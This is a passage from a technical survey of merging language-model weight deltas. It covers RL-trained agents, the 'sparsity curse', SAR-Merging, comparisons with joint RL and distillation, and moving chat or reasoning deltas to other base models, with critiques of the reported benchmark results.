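The rescaling in RAM+ can't make up for such a small unique part. For the coding agent,

ρ = 93.7 / 6.3 = 14.9

λ without the limit = 1 + 0.1 × 14.9 = 2.49

λ with the limit = 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.2

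The coding agent's factor reaches the upper bound of 1.2, while those for the tool and memory agents are about 1.15 and 1.11. The formula assumes the coding agent loses 10% of its shared contribution, or 9.4% of its whole delta's contribution. The unique part makes up 6.3% of the whole, so enlarging it by a fifth restores only 0.2 × 6.3 = 1.3 of those 9.4 percentage points.

The assumed 10% loss is probably too low. When RAM averages two unrelated changes of equal size, each contributes half as much as before, which would make r about 0.5. Without the limit, the coding agent's factor would then be 8.4, which would badly distort its unique changes, so r and α are best seen as tuning settings. The average score over the twelve main measures peaked at r = 0.1 and fell to 65.4 at r = 0.2.

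RAM may help the coding agent more through its shared changes. When exactly two agents changed a weight, RAM keeps half of each change, while averaging all three models keeps only a third. The published percentages imply that at least a third of the coding agent's changes are to such weights. The memory agent shares 28.5% of the model's weights with other agents, and the tool agent shares 27.3%. The extra 1.2% must be weights that only the memory and coding agents changed, which is over a third of the 3.2% that the coding agent changed.

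If all changes were equally large, averaging would keep 33% of the coding delta's own contribution, and RAM would keep about half (43% to 53%). Unique changes account for 4 percentage points of RAM's improvement over averaging, and better treatment of shared changes accounts for at least 5.

The evidence for dilution is stronger for the tool and memory agents, which have many unique changes. On the broader measures, task arithmetic kept 57% of the tool agent's gain over the base and 59% of the memory agent's, while RAM kept 98% and 92%. For the coding agent, the share rose only from 76% to 87%. RAM helped most where it had the largest number of unique changes to protect, as the dilution explanation predicts.

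### A plain sum should have avoided it

Task arithmetic dilutes unique changes only if its scale is below 1. Yuan and colleagues write the method as a scaled sum and say they searched scales from 0.1 to 1.0 for the best performance. At 1.0, task arithmetic keeps every unique change at full size, as RAM does. The two merged models would then differ only on shared weights, apart from changes below the cut-off, so any advantage RAM had would come from averaging shared changes rather than from avoiding dilution.

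The results of merging only the coding and tool agents are puzzling. Both agents changed at most 3.2% of the same weights, because the coding agent changed no more than that share of the model. RAM and a plain sum should therefore produce nearly the same model. Yet RAM averaged 59.2% across the eight coding and tool measures, while the best task arithmetic result was 49.3%. On tool use alone, RAM scored 76.2%, the tool specialist 73.6%, and task arithmetic 58.1%.

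One explanation is that adding the changes on those few shared weights does great damage. Another is that the software multiplied an average by the scale, so a scale of 1.0 would give the ordinary average and the search never included a plain sum. The paper describes task arithmetic elsewhere as global averaging, which makes the second explanation plausible, but it doesn't report which scale performed best. The score of the unscaled sum would show whether RAM's gain comes from avoiding dilution or from the way it treats shared weights.

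Halving the tool agent's changes also can't explain every pairwise result. When task arithmetic merged the tool agent with the memory agent, the merged model scored 74.9% on tool use, slightly above the specialist. If both searches had chosen the same scale, the tool agent's unique changes would have shrunk equally in both merges, but its skill survived in only one. The memory agent's delta may have helped, since it improves two of the four tool-use scores by itself.

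DARE's results also fit this explanation poorly. Yuan and colleagues argue that random dropping can destroy the few changes an RL model depends on, and that the later scaling dilutes the rest. But DARE with task arithmetic was the strongest of the older methods on the main measures, five points ahead of task arithmetic alone, so these RL deltas evidently tolerated some dropping.

The paper explains the weakening differently for TIES, which leaves true zeros out of its average. One agent's tiny changes are still counted if they survive trimming, and they can dilute another agent's larger change to the same weight. Trimming may do just as much harm, since keeping the largest 20% of entries discards 57% of the tool agent's changes and 63% of the memory agent's. The search also allowed keeping 10% or 30%, but even at 30% TIES would discard more than a third of each agent's changes.

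### What RAM can and cannot repair

RAM fully repairs dilution when only one agent changed a weight, and partly repairs it when several but not all agents did. It is therefore most useful for merging a few deltas with little overlap, provided the changes unique to each delta work at full size.

RAM's benefit shrinks as more agents are merged. Yuan and colleagues found that when they added two agents from the Qwen base, for a total of five, the share of the tool agent's changes that were unique to it fell from 40.8% to 26.1%, and the memory agent's share fell from 47.5% to 21.9%. With enough agents, nearly every changed weight is shared, and RAM does little except average them.

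RAM can't repair sign conflicts, because it checks only which agents changed a weight, not the direction of each change. If one agent raises a weight by 3 and another lowers it by 3, RAM treats this as shared knowledge and averages the two changes, leaving the weight at its base value. Yuan and colleagues don't report how often their three agents disagree. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (McClendon, 2026) later reported that the signs for two other RL agents agreed on 51.9% of shared weights, about what chance would give. If the original three agents disagree about as often, RAM averages many opposing changes.

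Even when two agents change a weight in the same direction, the changes may support different skills, such as coding and tool use. Each agent may then need its own change at full size. RAM can't distinguish this from two agents learning the same thing, and it averages the changes in both cases.

Two changes can interact even when they affect different weights. In the two-weight network y = v·u·x, RAM would class a change to u and a change to v as unique and keep both in full, along with their interaction.

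## Do RL-trained models merge worse than supervised ones?

There is no good evidence that RL-trained models generally merge worse than supervised ones. One study found that merging RL models can produce a model worse than their shared base, but some of its scores look unreliable, and other teams have merged RL models with little or no loss. In other studies, the clearest failures came from deltas that included SFT.

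### The case for a "sparsity curse"

In *Sparsity Curse*, Wu and colleagues merged pairs of public models trained for mathematics. Their three 7B RL models all started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. MATH-RL was trained with GRPO, and Oat-Zero and GPG with related algorithms. RL left 86% of MATH-RL's weights unchanged, 77% of Oat-Zero's and 47% of GPG's. For comparison, they also merged two models they label as SFT, Aryabhata-1.0 and Satori-SFT-7B. Each cell in the table below gives accuracy on GSM8K, then on MATH.

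| 7B models | MATH-RL + Oat-Zero | MATH-RL + GPG | Oat-Zero + GPG | SFT pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared base | 86.0 / 71.5 | 86.0 / 71.5 | 86.0 / 71.5 | 86.0 / 71.5 |
| Mean of the two parents | 89.1 / 76.3 | 85.8 / 75.1 | 87.5 / 78.8 | 86.5 / 58.5 |
| Averaging | 82.4 / 63.0 | 83.0 / 63.3 | 78.4 / 60.8 | 94.2 / 71.9 |
| Task arithmetic | 78.7 / 54.3 | 80.6 / 66.0 | 78.1 / 46.7 | 92.0 / 71.3 |
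| TIES | 74.9 / 55.0 | 81.9 / 62.9 | 74.8 / 57.3 | 90.9 / 71.1 |
| DARE | 83.2 / 63.4 | 83.5 / 62.7 | 80.4 / 60.8 | 95.5 / 72.3 |
| RAM | 73.0 / 53.5 | 81.8 / 62.8 | 74.1 / 60.3 | not given |
| SAR-Merging | 86.6 / 70.8 | 87.3 / 68.5 | 83.6 / 68.6 | not given |

With every older method, the merged RL pairs performed worse than the average of their parents, while the merged SFT pair performed better. The pattern was less clear for the 1.5B models, which started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B.

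| 1.5B models | DeepScaleR + RLinf | DeepScaleR + E1 | RLinf + E1 | SFT pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared base | 57.2 / 33.9 | 57.2 / 33.9 | 57.2 / 33.9 | 57.2 / 33.9 |
| Mean of the two parents | 62.9 / 60.2 | 63.0 / 57.9 | 67.3 / 65.2 | 68.3 / 49.0 |
| Averaging | 55.6 / 47.3 | 55.6 / 47.3 | 55.4 / 48.3 | 70.1 / 45.3 |
| Task arithmetic | 65.4 / 50.5 | 56.8 / 50.1 | 71.9 / 51.8 | 60.3 / 34.6 |
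| TIES | 65.4 / 48.1 | 56.3 / 52.9 | 61.9 / 49.6 | 70.5 / 42.1 |
| DARE | 60.6 / 48.3 | 57.7 / 51.4 | 58.8 / 50.3 | 69.7 / 42.0 |
| RAM | 60.8 / 49.6 | 54.4 / 51.6 | 65.2 / 50.7 | not given |
| SAR-Merging | 68.3 / 58.7 | 66.8 / 59.3 | 70.5 / 59.5 | not given |

Here the SFT pair, lul-SFT and MiniMath, also lost 4 to 14 points on MATH under every method. This range overlaps with the RL pairs' losses, so RL and SFT differ much less than at 7B.

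Wu and colleagues also merged DeepScaleR with DeepCoder, an RL model for programming. The parents scored 32.9% and 36.6% on HumanEval, while models merged with the older methods scored between 9.8% and 16.5%.

### How SAR-Merging works

The method that Wu and colleagues propose, Sensitivity-aware Resolving Merging (SAR-Merging), treats conflicting changes differently from the rest:

1. Find the weights that the two models changed in opposite directions.
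2. For each of these weights, estimate how sensitive each model is to it, using a small validation set such as some GSM8K problems. The estimate is the average of (∂ log p(answer) / ∂ weight)².
3. Keep only the more sensitive model's change to that weight. Where the changes don't conflict, add them.
4. Among the changes that only one model made, take the smaller half, drop 20% at random and enlarge the survivors by 1/0.8.
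5. Scale the result and add it to the base.

Suppose one model raises a weight by 4 and the other lowers it by 3. TIES would keep the +4 because it is larger, and RAM would average the two to +0.5. SAR-Merging would keep the −3 if the second model is more sensitive to that weight.

SAR-Merging scored highest in 11 of the 12 comparisons on RL pairs in the tables, and it kept 30.9% on HumanEval in the mathematics-and-code merge. Choosing by sensitivity was its most important step. Without it, the MATH score for the merge of MATH-RL and Oat-Zero fell from 70.8% to 63.5%.

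Even so, all three of SAR-Merging's 7B merges scored below the base model on MATH. If its validation problems came from GSM8K, the comparison also favours it on that benchmark, because averaging, TIES and DARE use no data. Nobody ran it on the SFT pairs, so the results don't show that it repairs something specific to RL.

### Dilution cannot push a model below its base

Signal dilution only moves a model back towards the base, so a diluted merge should score between the base and its parents. But when the older methods merged 7B RL models, all 15 merges scored below the base on both GSM8K and MATH. At 1.5B, 6 of 15 scored below it on GSM8K and none did on MATH. Something besides dilution, possibly a harmful interaction between the deltas, must have pulled scores below the base.

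Wu and colleagues attribute the poor merging of RL-trained models to the directions of their updates. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for two updates that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles, and found values near zero in almost every layer for one pair of RL-trained models at each model size. They call these updates "near-orthogonal shortcuts" that are fragile when combined. They don't report the same measurement for a pair of SFT models.

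Right angles alone don't explain the damage. For two deltas,

‖τ₁ + τ₂‖² = ‖τ₁‖² + ‖τ₂‖² + 2 τ₁·τ₂

and the last term is zero when they are orthogonal, so neither delta cancels the other. Averaging then halves each one. To first order, the averaged model should land near the mean of its parents, well above the base. A fall below the base requires strong curvature between the models, and the cosine doesn't measure curvature.

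Sign conflicts don't explain it either. DeepScaleR and E1 conflicted on only 0.56% of weights, but the model made by averaging them scored 10.6 points below their mean score on MATH.

The other evidence comes from the models' internal activations on GSM8K prompts. Wu and colleagues projected these onto two dimensions and estimated how densely the models filled each region. The SFT models and their merge lay along one broad ridge, while the RL models lay along a narrow one. The merged RL model sat at a point where the density curved upwards (+0.139), which they interpreted as a sign of instability. However, one of the RL parents worked well even though the curvature at its position was also slightly positive (+0.027). The projection also leaves out a third of the variation.

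### Some of the scores look wrong

DeepCoder scored 57.3% on MATH's competition problems but only 4.8% on GSM8K's grade-school problems, which are much easier. The test software was therefore probably failing to extract DeepCoder's answers. Wu and colleagues say only that they used "classical answer extraction methods".

Averaging DeepScaleR with RLinf gave 55.64% on GSM8K and 47.34% on MATH, and averaging it with E1 gave the same scores. Two different merged models are unlikely to match on both tests, so this may be a copying error, or the same file may have been tested twice.

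*Sparsity Curse* reports a score of 33.9% on MATH for the 1.5B base, but DeepSeek's report gives the same model 83.9% on a 500-problem subset. Models of this kind write long answers, and a tight length limit would cut off many of those answers. The implementation details in *Sparsity Curse* don't mention a limit.

The mathematics-and-code merge is odd for another reason. DeepScaleR and DeepCoder both changed 18.45% of the weights, and they conflicted on 1.92%:

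1.92 / 18.45 = 10%

The two models' changes had the same sign in about 90% of the weights they both changed. For MATH-RL and Oat-Zero, the figure is 51%, about what chance would give. The 90% agreement suggests that the first pair shares part of its RL training. Averaging that pair still lowered HumanEval to 15.2%, even though models with such high agreement should be unusually safe to average.

The 7B SFT pair is also a poor basis for comparison. Satori-SFT-7B scored only 45.5% on MATH, which pulled the parents' mean down to 58.5%. The merged model beat that mean by about 13 points, but it beat the better parent, which scored 71.5%, by only 0.4 points. On GSM8K, the merged model beat both parents by more than 7 points, but clearer answer formatting could produce a gain that large, as it may have done for the GSM8K reasoning vector.

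The comparison also depends on the labels being right. If Aryabhata-1.0's training included any RL, the pair that merged best would be partly an RL pair. At least one label is imprecise, since the same list describes Qwen2.5-Math-7B as an SFT version of Qwen2.5-7B, although Qwen made it by further pretraining.

The 7B merges may still have been damaged, since the drops are large and the RL parents and the base were tested with the same software. But if merging changed how the models wrote their answers, some of the apparent loss of skill could come from answers the software couldn't read.

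### A tie on AppWorld, with a caveat

McClendon compared merging with joint RL on AppWorld, where a model completes tasks in simulated apps and hidden unit tests check the outcome. McClendon trained one specialist on easy tasks, one on medium tasks and a joint model on both, all starting from Qwen3-8B.

All three used low-rank adaptation (LoRA) with a rank of 16. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose scaled product is the update.

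| Model | Tasks completed | Mean share of unit tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before RL | 6.6% | not given |
| Easy-task specialist | 12.5% | 37.9% |
| Medium-task specialist | 13.7% | 52.3% |
| TIES merge | 14.3% | 44.6% |
| RAM+ merge | 15.5% | 45.9% |
| Joint RL | 16.1% | 53.9% |

The merges, the specialists and the joint model did not differ significantly in how many tasks they completed. Joint RL solved 14 tasks that RAM+ missed, and RAM+ solved 13 that joint RL missed.

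The deltas that merged without obvious harm were also nearly orthogonal, with a cosine of 0.06 to 0.10. To check that this value was not a by-product of LoRA, McClendon compared it with the cosine between random adapters of the same shape, which was below 0.0001, and between two checkpoints from one run, which was about 0.8. The cosine between the specialists also rose during training, from 0.002 after the first iteration to 0.103 after the ninth. Their supports overlapped by about 65%, but this is weak evidence of shared learning because both adapters modify the same matrices.

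The tie is weak evidence that merging doesn't hurt performance. Almost none of the models could solve the 63 hardest of the 168 tasks, and each model was trained only once, for about ten RL iterations. The 95% confidence interval for the joint model runs from 10.7% to 21.4%, so a difference of several points could easily go unnoticed.

In the last column, however, joint RL and the medium-task specialist both passed significantly more unit tests than either merge. McClendon warns against reading much into this, since the ranking changes with the metric and another training run might differ. But the RL reward was the share of unit tests passed, so the merges probably lost some of what RL had taught, even though they finished about as many tasks.

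The experiment had no SFT specialists, so it can't show whether RL models merge worse than supervised ones.

### Merging against joint RL and distillation

Larger experiments have since compared merging with joint RL and distillation. In multi-teacher on-policy distillation, a new student model generates its own answers, and the specialist for that kind of prompt scores every token. The student learns to match the specialist's token probabilities.

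In *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) took two Qwen3 models and trained RL specialists from each in mathematics, science, code, instruction following and tool use. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) covers the same five skills but begins with a new SFT stage on Qwen3-4B-Base. In *Replay, Don't Resample*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2026) used three specialists, for web-style search, database queries, and mathematics with a code tool. In each experiment, the specialists share a starting checkpoint and their deltas come only from RL.

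The table gives average scores within each experiment. The specialists' column uses the matching specialist for each test.

| Experiment | Before RL | Specialists | Best weight merge | Joint RL | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five skills, Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 57.0 | 63.9 | 63.7 | 62.3 | 63.3 |
| Five skills, Qwen3-8B | 42.0 | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.6 | 53.2 |
| Five skills, Qwen3-4B-Base after SFT | 48.0 | 60.2 | 61.0 | 61.2 | 61.6 |
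| Mathematics, search and SQL | 28.2 | 59.3 | 56.8 | 52.5 | 58.1 |

In the first three rows, merging matches the specialists on average. In the last row, it keeps 92% of their gain. Joint RL looks weak in that row partly because it trained on 576 answers per step, while the three specialists together used 1,536.

Wu, Yang and colleagues also merged specialists whose deltas were nearly orthogonal. In the layer they examined most closely, the highest cosine between any two deltas was about 0.05, between the 8B mathematics and science specialists. Near-orthogonality therefore can't explain why the merges in *Sparsity Curse* failed.

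Plain averaging did worse than the methods in the table, but its results are what we would expect from dilution. In *To Mix or To Merge*, a model averaged from five specialists scored 53.7%, kept 47% of their gain, and beat the starting checkpoint on all nine tests. A model averaged from Yue and colleagues' three specialists scored 46.1% and kept 58% of their gain.

A merged model's average score can hide a loss in one skill. Wu, Yang and colleagues summed the five deltas at a scale of 0.6. On IFBench, a test of instruction following, the 4B specialist raised the score from 30.3% to 49.0%, but the merged model reached only 41.0%, losing about 40% of that gain. On the AIME 2026 mathematics competition, the merged model scored 61.6%, above the specialist's 58.4%. Mathematics, science and code helped one another but did not help instruction following.

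The "Merging" column in the main results of *To Mix or To Merge* is easy to misread because it contains the distilled model's scores. The weight merges appear separately, and TIES has the highest score among them at 61.0%. In one result, the weight-merged model was far better than the model trained jointly with RL at judging whether its own reasoning was correct, averaging 82.3% against 58.1%.

Computing time may decide the choice in practice. Merging takes minutes once the specialists exist. In experiments by Wu, Yang and colleagues, joint RL took 58% to 67% of the computing time needed to train five specialists, while distillation added 14% to 19% to the specialists' training time.

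### Merges that collapsed when the deltas included SFT

In *Building Multi-Task Agentic LLMs via Two-Phase Distillation*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained four specialist models from Qwen3-8B. They trained the two text-game models (sudoku and mastermind) with RL alone, and the two customer-service models (airline and telecoms) with SFT and then RL.

| Success rate | Airline | Telecoms | Sudoku | Mastermind |
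|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 53.5 | 85.9 | 92.8 | 77.3 |
| Average of all four | 38.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average of the two game specialists | not merged | not merged | 88.2 | 46.6 |
| Task arithmetic on the two game specialists | not merged | not merged | 66.9 | 74.8 |

The airline delta was much longer than the others, mostly because of its SFT stage, and it dominated the merge. Merging only the two RL deltas worked far better, though performance on one of the games still dropped under each method. In this experiment SFT made merging harder, the opposite of what we would expect from a sparsity curse.

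Two-phase distillation avoided the collapse. The student first copied answers from all four specialists, then wrote its own answers while the specialists scored its tokens. It reached 51.4% on airline, 94.8% on sudoku and 78.6% on mastermind. Training with only the second phase worked poorly on telecoms, probably because the student rarely got far enough on its own for the specialist's scores to help.

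Wang, Xu and colleagues also merged mathematics and code specialists trained with RL from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The specialists scored 42.8% on AIME 2024 and 26.4% on LiveCodeBench. Averaging them gave 40.6% and 23.4%, and task arithmetic gave 41.0% and 25.1%. Merging lowered the scores by at most 3 points here, whereas it more than halved the HumanEval score in the 1.5B experiments in *Sparsity Curse*, which used the same base and the same two skills.

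Merging also failed for robot planners whose deltas mixed SFT and RL. In *Generalizing Agentic Robotics via Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, Liu, Dao and colleagues (2026) trained two 9B specialists, each with its own SFT and then RL, to control different simulated robots by calling software tools. The specialists averaged 56.9% on their own robots. Averaging their weights gave 47.3%, and adding both full deltas gave 24.2%, barely above the base model's 20.1%. Joint RL reached 56.1%, and multi-teacher distillation reached 58.9%. Both deltas include SFT on how to call tools and finish tasks, so adding them in full may apply much of that training twice.

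### The same robot specialists before and after RL

Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) come closest to a matched comparison in *Train Together or Merge Later?*. They trained 18 specialists, one for each simulated kitchen task, as LoRA adapters for GR00T N1.5, a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. They merged the specialists after SFT, continued training each one with RL, and merged them again with the same methods.

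| Mean success rate | After SFT | After SFT and RL |
|---|---|---|
| Separate specialists | 65.6 | 76.2 |
| Averaging | 49.6 | 52.3 |
| TIES | 52.9 | 54.2 |
| ISO-CTS | 54.1 | 56.3 |
| TSV-Merge | 54.7 | 61.4 |
| SSR-Merge | 58.9 | 62.8 |
| One model trained on all tasks | 58.1 | 60.7 |
| PolicyWeave | 64.7 | 74.1 |

RL improved every merged model, but it improved the specialists more. The gap between the specialists and their average grew from 16.0 points to 23.9, and the gap for SSR-Merge, the best of the fixed merges, doubled from 6.7 to 13.4. Two of the fixed merges still beat joint RL, which used a similar number of steps.

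Zhang and colleagues' method, PolicyWeave, kept nearly all of the gain. For each task, it uses the first camera image and the instruction to choose which specialists to merge, and it often chooses only one. Its success is therefore better evidence for picking the right specialist than for combining 18 deltas.

This experiment is better evidence than a comparison of unrelated public models because it holds the base model, tasks and merging methods fixed. But the later deltas contain both SFT and RL, and they come from more training, so extra SFT that raised the specialists to 76.2% might have widened the gap just as much.

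Incompatible components can greatly reduce a merged model's success even when no RL is involved. When Zhang and colleagues let each SFT specialist adapt the layers that convert between the model's internal numbers and physical movements, four merging methods averaged 17.0% success. The average was 52.8% when all the specialists kept the original layers, although the specialists themselves performed about equally well in both cases.

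### What could explain the split

LoRA is an unlikely explanation. Wu, Yang and colleagues trained full-weight and LoRA versions of every specialist, and the full-weight merges scored about a point higher at both model sizes.

Differences in training recipe are a more plausible explanation. In the successful merges, one team trained all the specialists from the same checkpoint with similar settings. The models in *Sparsity Curse* came from different teams, which may have used different prompt templates, answer formats and answer lengths. A merged model could mix two formats and follow neither reliably. But models from different teams don't always merge badly. The coding, tool-use and memory agents that Yuan and colleagues merged also came from separate projects, and even task arithmetic kept more than half of each agent's gain.

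The evaluation is the most likely cause of at least part of the split. The 1.5B results disagree sharply with those of Wang, Xu and colleagues on the same base model, and answer extraction visibly failed for one parent model. Separate recipes would make this worse, since software that extracts answers in one team's format may miss answers in another's. Counting the unreadable and cut-off answers from each merged model would show how much of the loss was real.

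If RL itself increases the loss from merging, the robot experiment gives the best indication of how much. In that experiment, merging lost 4 to 9 more points after RL than before it, depending on the method, but none of the merged models got worse.

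## When does a chat or reasoning delta fail on another base model?

A chat or reasoning delta usually works on a recipient model that shares nearly all of its donor's pretraining, but it can badly damage one that doesn't. The recipient may also lose its own language or specialist skills, even if it chats or reasons better afterwards. Almost all the evidence comes from deltas that include SFT, and only one set of results comes close to isolating an RL delta.

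### The same function can have different weights

Suppose a donor network has two hidden units. Unit 1 copies input a, unit 2 copies input b, and the output is 2a + b. Training raises unit 2's output weight from 1 to 4, so the output becomes 2a + 4b. The delta for the two output weights is (0, +3).

The recipient also computes 2a + b, but with its units in the opposite order. Unit 1 copies b with an output weight of 1, and unit 2 copies a with an output weight of 2. Adding the delta raises unit 2's output weight from 2 to 5, so the change meant for b is applied to a.

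| Input (a, b) | Trained donor: 2a + 4b | Recipient plus delta: 5a + b |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 5 |
| (0, 1) | 4 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 6 | 6 |

The last row shows that a narrow test can miss the error. Reordering the delta to (+3, 0) before adding it fixes the error.

Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025), in *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*, write the reordering for any layer with weights W and biases b. If P is a matrix that reorders the hidden units, the network computes the same function after these changes:

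W′ = PW, b′ = Pb, W′_next = W_next Pᵀ

One method searches for the ordering of hidden units, P, that makes the donor's base most similar to the recipient, then applies P to the delta. Finding the best order is hard because a layer with only ten hidden units has 3,628,800 possible orders.

### Attention layers and tokenizers add more ways to mismatch

In an attention layer, the model computes a query vector q for each token and a key vector k for each token it can look back at. The dot product q·k determines how much one token draws on the other. Rotating both vectors by the same rotation R leaves this score unchanged, and so does multiplying one by a number α and dividing the other by it:

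(Rq)·(Rk) = q·k

(αq)·(k/α) = q·k

Suppose the recipient's queries are twice as large as the donor's and its keys are half as large. A change to the keys then has twice the intended effect on the attention score, and a change to the queries has half the intended effect. Zhu and colleagues' experiment with two rotated layers showed that rotation matters for RL deltas too.

Each layer also has several attention heads, whose order is arbitrary. An alignment method that treats all the heads as one layer can move units between heads, which Rinaldi and colleagues call head contamination. The rearranged model then no longer computes the original function. They avoid this by first matching whole heads by the singular values of their weights, which don't depend on the order of rows and columns. They then reorder units only within each matched pair.

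A delta can also fail when the two models use different tokenizers. A tokenizer splits text into tokens and gives each one a number, and the embedding matrix holds one row of weights per number. If row 5,000 stands for an English word in the donor and a Chinese character in the recipient, adding the deltas row by row changes the weights for the wrong token. The matrix that produces the output scores has the same problem. Some developers therefore leave both matrices out of the transplant, but the donor's other layers were trained with the donor's versions of them.

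Matching tensor shapes are a poor test of compatibility because they show only that the delta can be added to the weights. The swapped recipient above has the right shapes. Two tokenizers can have vocabularies of the same size but assign different IDs to the same tokens, and a 4,096 × 4,096 attention matrix can hold 32 heads of 128 units or 64 heads of 64. A shared base model is better evidence, although models trained from the same base can still diverge during later training.

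### Further-pretrained versions of one base

The mismatch is mildest when someone continues pretraining a base model on another language or field, then adds the original model's chat delta. Huang, Li and colleagues (2023) popularised this recipe in *Chat Vector*. They subtracted the weights of Llama 2 from those of Llama 2-chat, which was trained with SFT and RL from human feedback. They then added the difference to 13-billion-parameter models further pretrained on Chinese.

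GPT-4 scored the answers to 80 translated questions from 0 to 10, and a language detector checked whether the answers were in Chinese. The last column shows how often the models gave unsafe answers to prompts about insults.

| Recipient | Scale of chat vector | Score | In Chinese, 80 questions | In Chinese, safety prompts | Unsafe, insults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional Chinese LLaMA | 1 | 7.03 | 92.5% | 62.6% | 13.5% |
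| Same, after Chinese SFT | 0 | 6.13 | 98.8% | 99.9% | 66.0% |
| Same, after Chinese SFT | 1 | 7.37 | 98.8% | 100% | 7.5% |
| Chinese-LLaMA | 1 | 7.07 | 65.0% | 20.9% | 2.5% |
| Chinese-LLaMA | 0.5 | 4.61 | 100% | 99.9% | 47.5% |
| Same, after Chinese SFT | 0 | 7.58 | 100% | 100% | 5.0% |
| Same, after Chinese SFT | 1 | 7.86 | 66.3% | 48.1% | 2.0% |
| Same, after Chinese SFT | 0.5 | 7.89 | 100% | 100% | 1.5% |

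The chat vector worked well on the Traditional Chinese model, especially after SFT in Chinese. On Chinese-LLaMA, it produced a competent chatbot that often answered in English. The quality score barely reflected this problem. Only 65% of the answers were in Chinese, so the average would have been at most 6.5 out of 10 if GPT-4 had given the others zero, but it was 7.07. The low rate of unsafe answers is also misleading, because most of the safe answers weren't in Chinese.

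Halving the delta's scale restored the model's Chinese but lost much of the effect of the chat training. The score fell to 4.61, and unsafe answers to insult prompts rose from 2.5% to 47.5%. Only the recipient model that already had SFT in Chinese kept both its Chinese and its chat skill at half scale.

This may happen because the two kinds of training push the first few tokens of an answer toward different languages. Further pretraining makes Chinese tokens more likely, while a chat delta learned mostly from English conversations makes English openings more likely. Once an answer starts in English, the model tends to continue in English, and it does so fluently because the shared base model could already write English well. Users therefore see less Chinese, though the delta may not have reduced the model's ability in Chinese.

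Huang and colleagues also used TMMLU+, a set of multiple-choice exams in Traditional Chinese, to test whether adding the chat vector made models lose knowledge. A smaller model scored 25.9% before the addition and 26.9% after. Guessing among four choices would score about 25%, so the model showed hardly any knowledge to begin with, and its scores are weak evidence for their conclusion that it kept its knowledge.

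"Chat Vector" didn't separate the SFT and RL parts of the Llama 2 delta. A delta from Tulu 2, whose developers used DPO instead of RL with a reward model, scored almost as well on the Traditional Chinese model, at 6.85, so the chat scores aren't evidence that RL produced the improvement.

Specialist knowledge can survive the addition of a chat delta better than language did here. In *Param∆ for Direct Weight Mixing*, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025) continued pretraining Llama 3.1 on a document about an unfamiliar subject, then added a chat delta. The resulting 8- and 70-billion-parameter models each correctly answered 76.7% of 60 questions about the document, while the ordinary Instruct models got none right.

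General skills suffered more in the smaller model. It scored 11.4 points lower than Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on BFCL, a tool-use test, 9.1 lower on HumanEval and 7.2 lower on multilingual grade-school mathematics. The 70B model lost 4.4, 1.2 and 0 points on the same tests. Reordered hidden units are an unlikely cause because the models share a base. Interference between the two kinds of training is more plausible, although the continued pretraining itself may have weakened these skills. Cao and colleagues don't report how well the models knew the document before the delta was added, so some of that knowledge may also have been lost.

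### Reasoning deltas on Japanese models

*Enhancing Japanese Large Language Models with Reasoning Vectors* used an SFT delta, with no RL. The donor, s1-32B, learned to reason by imitating 1,000 written-out solutions. The recipient was EZO, a version of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct adapted to Japanese. The table shows how many of the 30 AIME 2024 problems were solved in Japanese translation and in the original English.

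| Model | Japanese | English |
|---|---|---|
| EZO | 4 | 7 |
| EZO + 0.25 × delta | 6 | 8 |
| EZO + 0.5 × delta | 7 | 13 |
| EZO + 0.75 × delta | 10 | 15 |
| EZO + full delta | 10 | 16 |
| s1-32B | 9 | 14 |

The steady rise is encouraging, but each result comes from a single run, and the grading counted a response as correct if the right number appeared anywhere in it. AIME answers are whole numbers below 1,000, so a long response with many intermediate results is more likely to contain the right one by accident. Since reasoning training tends to lengthen responses, some of the gain could come from these accidental matches.

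The experiment also didn't measure whether EZO still answered in Japanese. A numerical answer is scored the same in any language, so a model that had switched to English, as Chinese-LLaMA did, would have lost no points.

rinna's *QwQ Bakeneko 32B* (2025) comes closer to RL. The Japanese company rinna took its further-pretrained version of Qwen2.5-32B and added 0.8 times the difference between QwQ-32B, a reasoning model trained with RL, and the original Qwen2.5-32B. It left out the embedding layer. The difference includes all of QwQ's post-training, so it isn't a pure RL delta.

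The finished model scored 8.81 on the first turn of a Japanese conversation test, compared with 8.58 for QwQ. On a broader set of Japanese tasks, it scored 78.3, above QwQ's 76.1 but below the 79.2 that the recipient scored before the addition. But rinna also trained the merged model on 1,300 examples from DeepSeek-R1 before testing it, so we can't tell from these scores what the addition alone achieved.

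*Adapting Language-Specific LLMs to a Reasoning Model in One Day* (2025) also used both merging and training, to combine a Thai model with the 70-billion-parameter R1 distillation. The resulting model averaged 83.4% on language and instruction tests, compared with 86.2% for the Thai model, and matched the distilled model on reasoning. The distilled model had learned its reasoning through SFT on R1's answers.

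### Moving a delta to the next version

Developers often want to reuse an old model's post-training when a new version of its base comes out. Cao and colleagues added the Llama 3 chat delta to the Llama 3.1 base. They describe the original post-training as several rounds of SFT, DPO and RL. The table shows some of the 70B results and includes API-Bank as a second test of tool use.

| Test | Llama 3.1 base | Llama 3.1 base + Llama 3 delta | Llama 3 Instruct | Llama 3.1 Instruct |
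|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 66.2 | 83.9 | 81.5 | 87.7 |
| HumanEval | 39.0 | 78.7 | 80.5 | 80.5 |
| GSM8K | 1.3 | 92.3 | 93.3 | 95.4 |
| MATH | 16.2 | 49.8 | 50.0 | 66.2 |
| API-Bank | 13.3 | 82.9 | 85.2 | 90.0 |
| Mean of all twelve tests | not given | 75.9 | 76.2 | 80.1 |

The paper's main result is that the transplant reaches about 95% of Llama 3.1 Instruct's performance. But Llama 3 Instruct, the donor, also reaches 95% without any transplant. On these tests, moving the donor's delta to the newer base gave no gain over the donor itself at 70B. At 8B, the transplant beat the donor by about one point on average, and more than half of that gain came from IFEval.

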